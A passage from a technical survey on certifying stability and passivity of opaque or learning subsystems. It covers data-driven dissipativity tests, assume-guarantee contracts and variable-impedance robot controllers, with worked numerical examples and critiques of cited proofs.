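An outsider usually cannot record the state, so Koch and colleagues replace it with the last l inputs and outputs, where l must be at least the subsystem's lag. The lag is the number of consecutive outputs needed to work out the state when the inputs are known. It is never more than n, the number of state variables, so an upper limit on n is enough to choose l. If a suitable P exists and the input is persistently exciting of order n + l + 1, the subsystem is dissipative. If no suitable P exists, the subsystem is not dissipative, even if the input did not meet that excitation condition.

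The limit on memory cannot be determined from the recording. Suppose the box adds 3·u(k − 1000) to the output of the sampled lag. A recording of 500 samples from rest would be identical to one of the lag alone, but the box's gain would be 5 instead of 2. A physical device with a few moving parts is unlikely to behave this way, but a program can do so with a short buffer.

### Noise, and a test on two water tanks

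When the data are noisy, many linear systems fit the same recording. Koch and colleagues assume a known limit on the noise and certify every system that fits. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.05 may have affected each recorded step of the lag. The coefficient 0.5 could then be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, and the input coefficient anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05. The largest gain among these systems is 1.05/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.33, so no smaller bound would hold for all of them. If the disturbance could reach 0.5, the first coefficient could be 1 and there would be no finite bound.

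Their first paper, which uses recorded states, tests a randomly generated system with four state variables, two inputs and two outputs. From six noise-free samples, the method recovered the system's passivity shortage of 0.83 exactly, and the bound loosened as the noise grew. The second paper describes the set of systems that match the data exactly instead of enclosing it in a larger set, and its computation no longer grows with the length of the recording.

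The second paper's example that uses only input and output data also has four state variables, a lag of 2 and a true gain of 3.73. The inputs were random values between −1 and 1, and the noise was at most 0.01 per step. The method gave guaranteed upper bounds on the gain, although for some recording lengths it found no bound.

In that example Koch and colleagues knew the lag exactly. When they used too large a value with noisy data, they found no useful bounds, because the equation that fits the data is then no longer unique. For instance, every noise-free recording of the sampled lag also satisfies

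y(k) = 2.5·y(k−1) − y(k−2) + u(k−1) − 2·u(k−2)

This equation has an additional motion that doubles at every step. Without noise, it does not affect the test, because the real subsystem never produces it. With noise, the input can excite it in some of the systems that match the data, so no finite gain bound holds for all of them. A cautious upper limit on an opaque subsystem's memory may therefore not be enough when the measurements are noisy.

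Koch and colleagues also tested a real system in which a pump fills one water tank, which drains into another. They recorded the pump voltage and both water levels every 0.4 seconds for 18 seconds. A physical model fitted to the data had a gain of 6.85, while a linear model fitted by least squares had a gain of 5.20. With a noise limit of 0.008, the guaranteed upper bound on the gain was 7.92. An engineer who trusted the linear model might accept a component with a gain of 0.18 in the feedback loop, but if the physical model is right, the product of the gains is 1.23, which exceeds the small-gain limit of 1.

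The guarantee holds only if the noise stays within the assumed limit. With limits of 0.0077 or less, the method found no bound because the data contradicted such low noise. With limits of 0.0115 or more, it found none because too many systems fitted the data. The limit of 0.008 is close to the lowest that the data allow, and the data cannot show that the noise stays below it. The noise term must also cover whatever the linear model leaves out, such as the dependence of a tank's outflow on the square root of the water level.

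### What replaces linearity

Adding two motions of a nonlinear subsystem does not generally give another possible motion. A test then needs some other assumption to connect the samples with everything in between:

| Approach | Main assumptions | Intended guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dense sampling | A limit on how sharply the behaviour can change between samples | The property holds throughout the sampled range |
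| Homogeneity | Scaling the state and inputs scales the next state equally, plus dense sampling | The property holds at every amplitude |
| Koopman model with error bounds | A real subsystem already known to be dissipative, plus dense sampling | The property holds outside a ball around the origin |
| Scenario and kernel methods | Independent random tests from a fixed distribution | Violations are rare in further tests of the same kind |

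The methods described below also use measured states.

Dense sampling relies on a Lipschitz constant K, which bounds how much the difference between the two sides of the dissipation inequality can change per unit of distance. If the inequality holds at every sample with a margin of at least δ, it also holds at every point within δ/K of a sample. If each variable has a range of 2 and the spacing is 0.1, each dimension needs 20 points, so a subsystem with four state variables and two inputs needs 20⁶ = 64 million points. At a thousand points per second, the test would take about 18 hours, not counting the time to bring the subsystem to each prescribed state. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 64.

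Testing subsystems separately makes the number of points grow exponentially with the dimension of each subsystem rather than that of the whole network, a benefit Zaker and colleagues claim for their method. With 20 points per dimension, ten six-dimensional subsystems would need 640 million points in total, whereas a grid over all 60 dimensions would need 20⁶⁰.

No sample spacing is fine enough near the equilibrium, where the margin vanishes because both sides of the dissipation inequality are zero when the state and input are zero. The homogeneous and Koopman methods avoid this point in different ways.

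Lavaei and Angeli (2025), in *From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks*, assume that multiplying the state and inputs by any positive number multiplies the next state by the same number. Linear subsystems satisfy this, and so do ReLU networks without biases. Samples at distance 1 from the origin then represent every amplitude, and the margin there can be positive. They applied the method to a nonlinear network of 10,000 subsystems whose connections were known.

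The Lipschitz constants are estimated from the steepest slopes between nearby samples. This estimate is guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so it could be too low if the samples miss a narrow steep region.

The version for networks with unknown connections has a more serious problem. It bounds the largest change in each subsystem's storage function and requires the sum of these bounds to be negative. But when a subsystem's state is zero, its storage function is at its minimum and cannot fall, so no correct bound is negative. The paper's two-subsystem example nevertheless reports a bound of about −0.021 for one subsystem, so either the sample coverage or the Lipschitz constant must be wrong. If the connections are known, each subsystem only has to satisfy its own dissipation inequality, in which the supply can cover a rise in storage. The idea still works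 in that case, as long as one uses the storage function's formula to check that it is positive.

A Koopman model describes a nonlinear system as a linear one with more variables. In *Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees*, Xu, Sivaranjani and Gupta (2025) train a neural network to compute these variables, z = φ(x). For a Duffing oscillator, the trained model was accurate but not dissipative. They then changed its matrices slightly to make it dissipative with a margin of ρ·|z|² + ν·|u|². If this margin outweighs the model's errors, the real oscillator should be dissipative too. They measured the errors at 500 × 500 states, and the guarantee covers states at least 1 unit from the origin.

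The printed proof does not establish this. It compares the supply rates of the model and the real system but leaves out the change in the storage function, so it does not account for errors in the predicted next state. The excluded region also matters, because the oscillator is not dissipative around its own equilibrium. With the state and input at zero, its output is 0.8, so the chosen supply rate, u·y − 0.01·y², equals −0.0064 at every step. The storage function would then have to keep falling while the state stays still, which is impossible.

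Scenario methods replace the grid with random tests. If 3,000 independent tests show no violation, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of further tests from the same distribution would show one. Kernel methods combine this kind of guarantee with flexible storage functions and supply rates, built from comparisons between data points. *Technical Report for Dissipativity Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Ye and Tang, 2025) looks for functions that satisfy the dissipation inequality at all recorded points with a large margin. For m samples, its bound on the probability that new data miss this margin by more than a set tolerance shrinks roughly as 1/m. The error from approximating the gain bound shrinks only as m^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many samples.

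Ye and Tang tested the method on a simulated distillation column with random changes to its feed. Such guarantees are useful if the subsystem receives similar inputs in operation. In a feedback loop, however, the other subsystem determines the inputs, and an oscillation could repeatedly supply the same rare input.

A failed search for a certificate does not prove a violation, because a nonlinear subsystem may have a storage function outside the family searched. Lavaei and Angeli state that failure of their algorithm does not mean the network is unstable.

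### A threshold that no test reached

Consider a memoryless neural controller with one input and one output:

φ(u) = 0.5·u − 2.5·max(0, u − 2) + 2.5·max(0, −u − 2)

For inputs within ±2, the controller is identical to the passive controller 0.5·u. Above 2, its output starts to fall, and beyond 2.5 it has the opposite sign to the input. At u = 3 the output is −1, so the controller gives out energy at a rate of 3. When connected in negative feedback to a lag with k = 2, the controller brings the state back to zero from any starting value within ±3.33. From starting values outside that range, the state grows without limit.

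Tests within ±2 give the same data for this controller as for 0.5·u, however many we run. A method that certifies one from those data must also certify the other. Raising the test amplitude does not solve this, because the threshold could be just above the new limit. A controller with memory could also change its behaviour after a particular sequence of inputs, or after running for longer than any test.

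Some prior knowledge would rule this out. The threshold in the example comes from the constants inside the two max functions. If the supplier guaranteed a memoryless ReLU network without such constants, the controller would be homogeneous, and tests at u = 1 and u = −1 would determine its output for every input. A guarantee that φ is non-decreasing with φ(0) = 0 would prove passivity without any tests, as with the monotone networks described earlier.

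A slope limit helps less. If the slope is never below −2, the measured value φ(2) = 1 shows that the output cannot become negative before u = 2.5, and the same holds on the negative side. If the engineer then clips the controller's input at ±2.5, the resulting controller is passive for every incoming signal, because clipping a single signal does not change its sign. This argument does not apply to controllers with memory, whose output also depends on past inputs.

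None of this helps if the supplier changes the controller after the tests. An update could replace 0.5·u with φ, and the old recordings would then describe a program that no longer runs. The buyer needs assurance that the installed version is the tested one, or that every update keeps the promised structure. Otherwise, the buyer has to repeat the tests after each update or monitor the energy flow while the controller runs.

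## Assume-guarantee contracts for stability

A buyer who cannot retest an opaque subsystem after every update can ask its supplier for a written promise that covers all versions. The supplier can rarely promise anything without knowing how the buyer will use the subsystem. An assume-guarantee contract therefore pairs an assumption about the signals the subsystem receives with a guarantee about how it behaves while the assumption holds. Computer scientists developed such contracts to check large programs piece by piece.

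### What a contract contains

Suppose the supplier's subsystem is a lag with a gain of 0.4. A contract could assume |u2| ≤ 10 and guarantee |y2| ≤ 4, provided y2 starts in that range. The lag satisfies this contract because inputs within ±10 cannot push its state beyond 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink (2021), in *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, say that a subsystem implements a contract if the guarantee holds with every system whose signals meet the assumption. The subsystem's supplier can therefore check it once against all the inputs that the assumption allows, without examining each customer's system.

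Some contracts are impossible to implement. For example, no subsystem of the kind studied can guarantee y = du/dt for every input u. But if the assumption allows only constant inputs, du/dt is zero, so a subsystem whose output is always zero meets the guarantee.

A new contract refines an old one if it allows every input the old one allowed and guarantees at least as much for those inputs. For example, the supplier might reduce the lag's gain to 0.3 and issue a contract with |u2| ≤ 12 and |y2| ≤ 3.6. This refines the old contract, so every buyer can install the update without a new analysis. An update that raised the gain to 3 would violate the old contract, which the supplier could discover without seeing any buyer's system.

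*Series composition of simulation-based assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (Shali, Heidema and colleagues, 2022) gives versions of implementation and refinement that efficient numerical algorithms can check, and shows how to combine the contracts of two subsystems in series.

Gain bounds and supply rates can also be written as assume-guarantee contracts. A gain bound is a family of contracts, one for each input size p, guaranteeing that |y| ≤ γ·p + β if |u| ≤ p, where β accounts for the effect of the starting state. A supply rate gives a contract with no assumption, because the inequality ∫ w(u,y) dt ≥ −V(x(0)) must hold for every input. A local passivity index adds the assumption that the starting state and the input are within the limits where the index is valid.

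The 2021 contracts can prescribe a differential equation between input and output, which is more specific than a supply rate. However, they consist of linear equations, so they cannot express an inequality such as a gain bound.

### Circular promises

Contracts without assumptions are easy to combine because each guarantee holds whatever the other subsystem does. If each guarantee depends on the other subsystem's behaviour, the reasoning can become circular. Suppose two subsystems each have a contract guaranteeing that their output stays at zero as long as their input does. Two wires, y1 = u1 and y2 = u2, satisfy these contracts. If we connect the wires in a ring, the signal can be 5 at all times. Both contracts are still satisfied, because neither input is zero and so neither guarantee applies.

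The same thing can happen when the subsystems have memory. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, give an example in which a subsystem receives its own output. With two copies that drive each other, it becomes

dx1/dt = √x2,  dx2/dt = √x1

Both states start at zero, and each stays there as long as the other does. But x1 = x2 = t²/4 is also a solution, in which both states leave zero at the same time, so neither guarantee fails before the other.

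Induction over time can rule this out. In discrete time, suppose that each output depends only on earlier inputs and that all guarantees hold at step 0. If the guarantees hold up to step k, so do the assumptions, and the guarantees therefore hold at step k + 1.

Continuous time has no next step, so Saoud and colleagues define a stronger form of satisfaction, which requires the guarantee to hold until slightly after time t whenever the assumption has held up to t. Suppose the guarantees eventually fail, and let T be the latest time up to which they all hold. If the signals are continuous and the permitted ranges include their endpoints, the guarantees still hold at T. One strongly satisfied contract in each loop then extends them beyond T, which is a contradiction. The guarantees therefore hold for as long as the trajectory exists.

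Delaying one output is enough to make the square-root example safe. A small gap between the contracts also works, because a continuous signal needs some time to cross it. For example, one supplier can guarantee |y2| ≤ 4 while the other assumes only |y2| ≤ 4.01.

Many differential equations need neither remedy when the guarantee is to stay in a set. Saoud and colleagues prove that ordinary satisfaction is enough if the equations are Lipschitz and each output is a Lipschitz function of the state alone. ReLU networks are Lipschitz, but the square root is not, because its slope is infinite at zero. A memoryless controller's output depends directly on its input, which breaks the condition on outputs, but we can treat the controller as part of the subsystem it drives.

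### From staying bounded to settling

The induction works because a signal that leaves a permitted set does so at a specific time. Failure to converge can't be tied to a specific time, because a signal that hasn't settled yet may still settle later.

The output of any lag converges to zero if its input does, whatever the gain. Two suppliers of lags with gain 2 can therefore both truthfully guarantee convergence on the assumption that the other lag's output converges. With plus signs in the loop, both outputs diverge, but the contracts remain satisfied because neither assumption holds. Guaranteeing that the outputs stay in a set does not ensure convergence either. Two lags with gain 1 and plus signs keep each other within ±1, but if both start at 1, they stay there.

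Proving convergence requires contracts with numerical bounds that tighten with each exchange. Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017) introduced contracts with adjustable bounds in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. Suppose the buyer's lag has a gain of 2 and receives an outside signal e1 of at most 0.1, while the supplier's lag has a gain of 0.4. Each contract now guarantees that if the input eventually stays within ±p, the output eventually stays within ±(gain × p), apart from an arbitrarily small margin.

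If y1 eventually stays within ±p, then y2 eventually stays within ±0.4p. That in turn keeps y1 within 2 × (0.4p + 0.1) = 0.8p + 0.2. If the supplier's gain is 0.6, the new bound is 1.2p + 0.2. Starting from a bound of 10, repeated exchanges give:

| Supplier's gain | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 8.2 | 6.76 | 5.61 | 4.69 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 12.2 | 14.84 | 18.01 | 21.81 | None |

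The first row proves that y1 eventually stays within any bound above 1. Without the outside signal, the limit is zero, so the loop settles. Each bound already holds from some time onwards when we use it to derive the next, so the reasoning is not circular.

In the second row, each new bound is weaker than the last, so the exchange proves nothing. Like other gain conditions, the exchange gives the same result for the unstable loop with plus signs and the stable loop with a minus sign.

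The starting bound of 10 also needs a proof. Al Khatib and Zamani (2020), in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*, iterate bounds this way for any number of subsystems but assume that a valid starting bound exists. With a gain of 0.4, induction over time can prove the bound. If |y1| ≤ 10, then |y2| ≤ 4, which keeps |y1| within 8.2, so signals that start in these ranges never leave them. With a gain of 0.6, the induction fails for every bound p on |y1|, because the resulting bound, 1.2p + 0.2, is always larger than p.

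Saoud and colleagues use the same idea to derive a small-gain theorem from contracts. If a subsystem with state x and input w satisfies |x| ≤ γ·|w| + β, with γ below 1, and its state is fed back as its input, then a state that starts within β/(1 − γ) of zero stays there. In the example, this limit is 0.2/0.2 = 1.

The theorem by Kim and colleagues covers properties other than bounds, including recurrence. They used it to certify that congestion on two connected freeway segments is intermittent. According to Saoud and colleagues, the theorem applies only in discrete time and requires at least one subsystem to satisfy some contract regardless of what the others do. An actuator with a hard output limit would meet this requirement.

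### Lyapunov functions as contracts

In April 2026, Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, showed that a Lyapunov function for input-to-state stability (ISS) can itself be read as a contract. It consists of two inequalities:

dV/dt ≤ α(u) − κ(V),  γ(y) ≤ V

The function α limits how fast the input can raise V, and κ describes how fast V decays. The second inequality is the guarantee that the output can be large only when V is large.

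To combine two contracts, we check how much of the decay the connections use up. For the lags with gains 2 and 0.4 and no outside signals, take V1 = x1² and V2 = 5·x2². Then

dV1/dt ≤ 4·u1² − V1,  dV2/dt ≤ 0.8·u2² − V2

Substituting the connections turns 4·u1² into 0.8·V2 and 0.8·u2² into 0.8·V1. The sum V = V1 + V2 therefore satisfies dV/dt ≤ −0.2·V. The connections cancel 80% of the decay, and the remaining 20% makes the loop settle. If the supplier's gain is 0.6, there is no decay left, and replacing the weight 5 with another value does not restore it.

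"Slack" is Capucci and Myers's term for the amount that the connections use up. Their rules combine the inequalities automatically, but someone still has to check that the total slack leaves enough decay for ISS. The small-gain condition therefore remains, but as a check on the wiring, which an integrator can make from the published functions α, κ and γ without seeing V or the state. The paper develops the algebra and leaves practical tools to future work.

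### Agreeing on the bounds

So far the bounds have been given, but separate owners of the subsystems would have to find compatible bounds. Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas (2023) let neighbouring subsystems negotiate them in *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems*.

Suppose there are no outside signals and the buyer needs |y1| ≤ 10. The buyer's lag has a gain of 2, so it meets this limit if |y2| ≤ 5. The supplier's lag, with a gain of 0.4, keeps |y2| ≤ 5 if |y1| ≤ 12.5. The buyer's limit of 10 is already below that, so the two owners agree. If the supplier's gain is 0.6 instead, the supplier needs |y1| ≤ 8.33. The buyer tightens the limit on y1 to 8.33 and asks for |y2| ≤ 4.17, and the supplier then needs |y1| ≤ 6.94. The limits keep shrinking until they exclude the starting states, and the negotiation fails.

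Tan and colleagues compute such limits with sum-of-squares programs, which require a polynomial model of each subsystem and its control law. The procedure needs no central optimisation, and in networks without loops it finds compatible contracts whenever they exist in the form it searches for. If all the subsystems are identical, it can also find a single shared contract whenever one exists in that form. In other networks, it may miss compatible contracts. A failure does not show that the network is unsafe, and the owners can merge some subsystems and try again. The contracts prove that the states stay in a safe set, but not that they converge.

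*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) negotiates contracts using each subsystem's resilience, the largest disturbance under which it still meets its specification. Each subsystem's resilience sets a limit on its neighbours' outputs, which tightens their specifications and changes their resilience in turn. If the negotiation stops, the contracts are correct. For two subsystems, they also allow the largest possible disturbances among ranges centred on zero. With more subsystems, several neighbours may have to share a subsystem's resilience, and a poor division makes the contracts stricter than necessary.

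Monir and colleagues applied this to a simulated microgrid of five units, whose voltages had to be within 45 V of the nominal 450 V at step 15. The computed assumptions ranged from ±24.7 for one load to ±75.7 for another. Meeting this specification does not establish stability, because the voltages could still drift away after step 15.

### An opaque supplier under contract

Under a contract, the supplier, who has the code, can verify a neural controller privately and publish only the assumption and the guarantee. The buyer has to trust the supplier, pay an auditor who is allowed to inspect the code, or rely on tests. Grid codes, which converter makers already have to meet, work in a similar way.

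The assumption can make the supplier's guarantee much easier to meet. For example, the supplier of the earlier neural controller with a hidden threshold could truthfully guarantee passivity for |u| ≤ 2, and the buyer could enforce that bound by clipping the controller's input.

If the assumption fails during operation, a fixed contract guarantees nothing, but a parametric contract still gives a weaker bound. In the example with gains 2 and 0.4, if the outside signal rises from 0.1 to 1, the long-run bound on y1 rises from 1 to 10. Al Khatib and Zamani prefer parametric contracts because a fixed contract has to allow for the worst permitted input even when the actual inputs are much smaller.

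In the earlier subsystem dx/dt = −x + x³ + u, a short input pulse that violates the agreed limits can push x past 1, and the state can then diverge even if all later inputs stay within the limits. A buyer who expects occasional violations therefore needs a guarantee of recovery, such as an ISS bound that covers the largest likely pulse.

Contracts can also help locate a fault. Saoud and colleagues define satisfaction up to each moment, which makes it possible to detect when a violation occurs. If the record shows that y1 exceeded 10 while |y2| was still at most 4 and |e1| at most 0.1, the buyer's subsystem broke its contract, whatever y2 did afterwards. An auditor can establish this from the interface signals, without seeing any network weights, if the recording is accurate enough to show which limit was exceeded first.

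An audit cannot show that a supplier has broken a long-run guarantee, because the supplier can always say that the signal needs more time. A contract meant for audits therefore needs a deadline. Similarly, a passivity contract needs a stated limit on the initial stored energy, or the supplier can attribute any excess output to that energy.

Sometimes the record contains no violation, as with the two diverging lags of gain 2. In such cases, whoever approved the connection is at fault for not checking that the bounds shrink around the loop.

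## Keeping a controller dissipative while it continues to learn

A supplier can check an update against its contract before installing it, but a controller that learns during operation changes while it is connected to its counterpart. Such a controller can be passive for every fixed setting of its parameters and still give out unlimited energy when those parameters change.

### A spring that creates energy

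Suppose a controller makes a robot's hand behave like a spring of stiffness K. Let x be the stretch, u = dx/dt the speed at which someone pulls the hand, and y = K·x the force. For any fixed K, the spring is passive with V = ½K·x². Now repeat four steps:

1. Stretch the spring by 0.1 m at 100 N/m, which takes 0.5 J.
2. Hold the hand still while the controller raises K to 200 N/m. Nothing moves, so no energy crosses the connection, but V doubles to 1 J.
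3. Let the hand return slowly. The spring gives back 1 J.
4. With the spring slack, lower K to 100 N/m again, which costs nothing.

Each cycle creates 0.5 J, which the robot's motors supply. The product rule shows where it comes from:

dV/dt = K·x·(dx/dt) + ½(dK/dt)·x² = u·y + ½(dK/dt)·x²

A test with K held constant leaves out the last term. Step 2 adds the same 0.5 J no matter how slowly K rises.

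The same omission can occur with any linear controller. If its matrices vary with time, the passivity condition on P becomes AᵀP + PA + dP/dt ⪯ 0, as Cherifi, Gernandt and colleagues (2024) set out in *Relationship between dissipativity concepts for linear time-varying port-Hamiltonian systems*. Testing at fixed parameters leaves out dP/dt. Morandin and Hinsen (2024), in *Dissipative energy functionals of passive linear time-varying systems*, proved that every passive linear time-varying system has a storage function that is quadratic in the state and may vary with time. But finding one requires the future values of the parameters, which are unknown while the controller is still learning.

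For a learning controller with parameters θ, we can treat θ as part of the state:

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)·(dx/dt) + (∂V/∂θ)·(dθ/dt)

A certificate for fixed parameters limits only the first term, even for networks that are dissipative by construction. For example, a recurrent equilibrium network satisfies its supply rate after every training step, but the step also changes the P in its storage function.

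Memoryless controllers are an exception because they store no energy. If u·φ(u) is nonnegative for every input u and every setting of the weights, the controller stays passive however the weights change. Equilibrium-independent passivity can still fail, because new weights may change the output at a constant input.

### Storage functions that do not depend on the parameters

The extra term vanishes if one storage function works for every θ. Whether it does can depend on how the parameters enter the equations. The lag dx/dt = −x + k·u, y = x has the storage function x²/(2k), so cutting k from 2 to 0.5 at x = 1 raises the stored energy from 0.25 to 1. Turning a gain down can therefore create energy. An equivalent lag for fixed k is

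dx/dt = −x + √k·u,  y = √k·x

With V = ½x², this version satisfies dV/dt = u·y − x² even if k changes arbitrarily fast.

A similar version of the spring is dz/dt = √K·u with y = √K·z and V = ½z². When K doubles during step 2, the force rises from 10 N to 14.1 N instead of 20 N, and the spring later returns only 0.5 J. But its force reaches zero 2.9 cm before the original rest position, so the robot positions less accurately.

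If the energy function H of a port-Hamiltonian network stays fixed, training can change all the network's other matrices during operation, because dH/dt = u·y − |Lᵀ∇H|² still holds at every instant.

San-Miguel, Alenyà and Puig (2022), in *Automated Off-line Generation of Stable Variable Impedance Controllers According to Performance Specifications*, look for a common Lyapunov function for a robot whose inertia, damping and stiffness all vary. They check an LMI at the eight combinations of extreme values, which covers everything in between. The damping has to be large enough for the range of stiffness. For a mass m on a spring with damping D, a common quadratic function exists exactly when

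D > √m·(√K_max − √K_min)

With a mass of 1 kg and stiffness between 100 and 200 N/m, the damping D must exceed 4.1 N·s/m. This guarantees that the robot settles when nobody touches it, but it does not make the robot passive at the hand, because slow movements can repeat the four-step cycle with almost no energy lost to damping.

### Limiting the rate of change

A controller can also change its parameters slowly enough for its own losses to cover the extra term. For a robot that behaves like a mass, spring and damper, with velocity v and outside force F, the stored energy ½m·v² + ½K·x² changes at the rate

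dV/dt = F·v − D·v² + ½(dm/dt)·v² + ½(dK/dt)·x²

Rate limits work for inertia because the damping loss and the inertia term both contain v². The robot stays passive if its inertia m grows no faster than twice its damping D, or dm/dt ≤ 2D. *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Talignani Landi, Ferraguti and colleagues, 2017) applies this limit to a robot that oscillated when the person guiding it stiffened their arm. The controller detected the oscillation in 0.165 seconds on average and could then raise the inertia. With damping of 30 N·s/m, the 2 kg inertia could grow at up to 60 kg per second. It can grow faster if the robot has recorded enough previously dissipated energy to cover the increase. Adding Δm at a speed of at most v_max requires at most ½Δm·v_max² of that energy.

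Stiffness is harder, because a hand that is held still loses nothing to damping. Kronander and Billard's *Stability Considerations for Variable Impedance Control* (2016) gives a rate limit that does not depend on the state. For constant mass and damping, its proof uses

V = ½m·(v + α·x)² + ½(K + α·D − α²·m)·x²

with α ≤ D/m, and the limit is dK/dt ≤ 2α·K. With m = 1 kg and D = 4 N·s/m, doubling the stiffness must take at least 0.09 seconds.

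However, the supply rate in this proof is F·(v + α·x), not the physical power F·v. While someone holds the spring stretched, v is zero but the supply rate is still F·α·x, which offsets the energy added by the rising stiffness. The limit therefore ensures that the robot settles when left alone, but not that it is safe with every passive object it touches.

*Input-to-State Stability of Variable Impedance Control for Robotic Manipulator* (Park and Choi, 2020) proposes a looser limit, dK/dt ≤ ((1 − a)/a)·K for any a between 0 and 1, and claims that it guarantees input-to-state stability. The proof multiplies an inequality by the negative number a − 1 without reversing its direction, and the result is false. A 1 kg mass with damping 0.1 and stiffness 100 + 50·sin(20t) meets the paper's conditions with a = 1/13, yet the amplitude of its oscillation doubles about every 0.6 seconds.

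Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, enforced passivity at the physical connection instead. A thousand times per second, their controller chooses the rates closest to the desired ones that satisfy

½(dm/dt)·v² + ½(dK/dt)·x² ≤ D·v²

The new method can therefore offset the energy added by a rise in stiffness by lowering the robot's apparent inertia while the robot is moving. On a seven-joint arm, it followed rapid changes between 400 and 600 N/m. A controller that draws on a limited store of energy ran short after about 15 seconds and had to reduce the stiffness, though that result depends on how much energy it started with. The new method needs an accurate model of the arm and a measurement of the outside force. On a single axis, it cannot stiffen a spring that someone is holding still, and neither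 can any other method that keeps this storage function.

### Adaptation laws that are passive

Some learning rules are designed so that the extra term cancels an error in the control law. Suppose a plant follows dx/dt = θ·x + u, where θ is an unknown constant. The controller keeps an estimate θ̂ and uses

u = v − (θ̂ + 1)·x,  dθ̂/dt = γ·x²

where v is now an outside signal and γ > 0 sets the speed of learning. The storage function includes the error in the estimate:

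V = ½x² + (θ̂ − θ)²/(2γ),  dV/dt = v·x − x²

The error in the estimate adds −(θ̂ − θ)·x² to the derivative of the first part of V, and the learning rule adds the same amount with the opposite sign to the derivative of the second. These terms cancel, so the loop is passive from v to x at any learning rate γ, even if θ is unknown and θ̂ never converges to it.

Robots use the same idea. *Adaptive Control based Friction Estimation for Tracking Control of Robot Manipulators* (2024) gives the usual form:

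τ = Y·π̂ − K_D·s,  dπ̂/dt = −Γ·Yᵀ·s

Here τ is the vector of joint torques, π̂ contains the estimated parameters, and s is a combination of velocity and position errors. Y is a known matrix that depends on the motion, and K_D and Γ are gains. *Adaptive Passivity-Based Pose Tracking Control of Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2022) proves that a cable robot with such a learning rule is passive from the feedback force to s, so a strictly passive feedback controller can close the loop. *Adaptive Control of Motor-Position-Controlled Flexible Joint Robots with Uncertain Joint Stiffness* (2026) extends the method to joints with springs of unknown stiffness.

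The cancellation requires the unknown parameters to enter the equations linearly. In a neural network, generally only the last layer's weights do. Even for the last layer, an error remains unless some choice of weights matches the unknown dynamics exactly. The true parameters θ must also stay constant, because if they drift, dV/dt gains the term −(θ̂ − θ)·(dθ/dt)/γ, which can be positive.

A bad first guess also counts as stored energy. With γ = 0.5 and an initial error of 3, the stored energy starts at 9 units, and a counterpart may receive up to that much before the controller has learned enough. As with the robot that follows Kronander and Billard's limit, the output s mixes position with velocity, so passivity from force to s is not passivity at the physical contact.

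### Freezing the controller between updates

A controller can learn in the background and install new parameters only after they are certified. Its parameters are fixed between updates, so the only extra energy is the jump at each update, V_new(x) − V_old(x). An update is safe whenever this jump is zero or negative. For the spring, that means raising K only when x = 0.

Small positive jumps are acceptable if their sum is finite. For example, a supplier could allow 0.5 J for the first update and half as much for each later one, for a total of at most 1 J. Capping each jump is not enough, because a controller that updates indefinitely could then give out unlimited energy. Zakeri and Antsaklis describe a related condition for controllers that switch among several versions, each with its own storage function. Whenever a version is switched back on, its storage must be no higher than it was the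 last time that version was switched on, and each version must also be passive on average while inactive.

If x exists only in the controller's memory, the update can multiply it by √(V_old/V_new), which removes the jump when both storage functions are quadratic. A physical quantity, such as the position of the hand, cannot be rescaled this way.

*Passive feedback control for nonlinear systems* (Breiten and Karsai, 2025) gives a controller design that suits this kind of update. The controller contains a model of the plant and is passive however the real plant behaves. Its storage function is the optimal cost of bringing the model from its current state to rest. An engineer can therefore install a controller based on a better model and calculate the resulting jump in storage exactly. Starting the new model at rest makes its storage zero but temporarily worsens control performance.

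Another method is to wait between updates until the loop has lost more energy than the next update adds. If the stored energy V decays at least as fast as e^(−λt) and an update multiplies it by at most μ, the wait must exceed (ln μ)/λ. However, λ is usually unknown when the counterpart is opaque, and a person who holds the spring stretched can keep V from decaying at all.

### Changing the controller after a fault

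The plant may change as well as the controller. Zakeri and Antsaklis (2019), in *A Data-driven Adaptive Controller Reconfiguration for Fault Mitigation*, estimate the plant's passivity indices during operation:

ρ_est = ∫ u·y dt / ∫ |y|² dt,  ν_est = ∫ u·y dt / ∫ |u|² dt

If an estimate falls below a threshold, a matrix that mixes the existing controller's inputs and outputs makes the controller more passive. In simulations, the method prevented three loops from becoming unstable. The faults, none of which were described to the algorithm, were a delay that grew to half a second, a sudden nonlinearity and a softening spring.

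These results are not a certificate. The estimates use only the inputs that have occurred, so they can be higher than the true indices but not lower. If the true ρ is −0.5 and the estimate is −0.2, raising the controller's ν to 0.3 appears sufficient but is 0.2 too low. The proof for the matrix also assumes that the matrix stays constant, because it relies on a gain bound for the controller's whole signal, and a changing matrix weights early and late parts of that signal differently.

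### Two learners in one loop

When both sides learn, the loop can still be unstable even if their combination is stable at every instant. For example, two lags in positive feedback might have gains that alternate every 0.1 time units between (2, 0.4) and (10, 0.08). The product is always 0.8, so the small-gain condition holds at each setting. But because the gains alternate so quickly, the loop behaves almost as if it had the average gains, 6 and 0.24, whose product is 1.44, and the states grow at a rate of about 0.2.

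The proof fails because the weights on the two storage functions would have to alternate too. The ratio λ2/λ1 must lie between 4 and 6.25 for the first pair of gains and between 100 and 156 for the second, so no single ratio works for both.

The problem disappears if each owner guarantees a fixed limit, for example k1 ≤ 2 and k2 ≤ 0.4. The storage function x² proves a lag's gain bound without containing k, so

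dV1/dt ≤ 4·u1² − y1²,  dV2/dt ≤ 0.16·u2² − y2²

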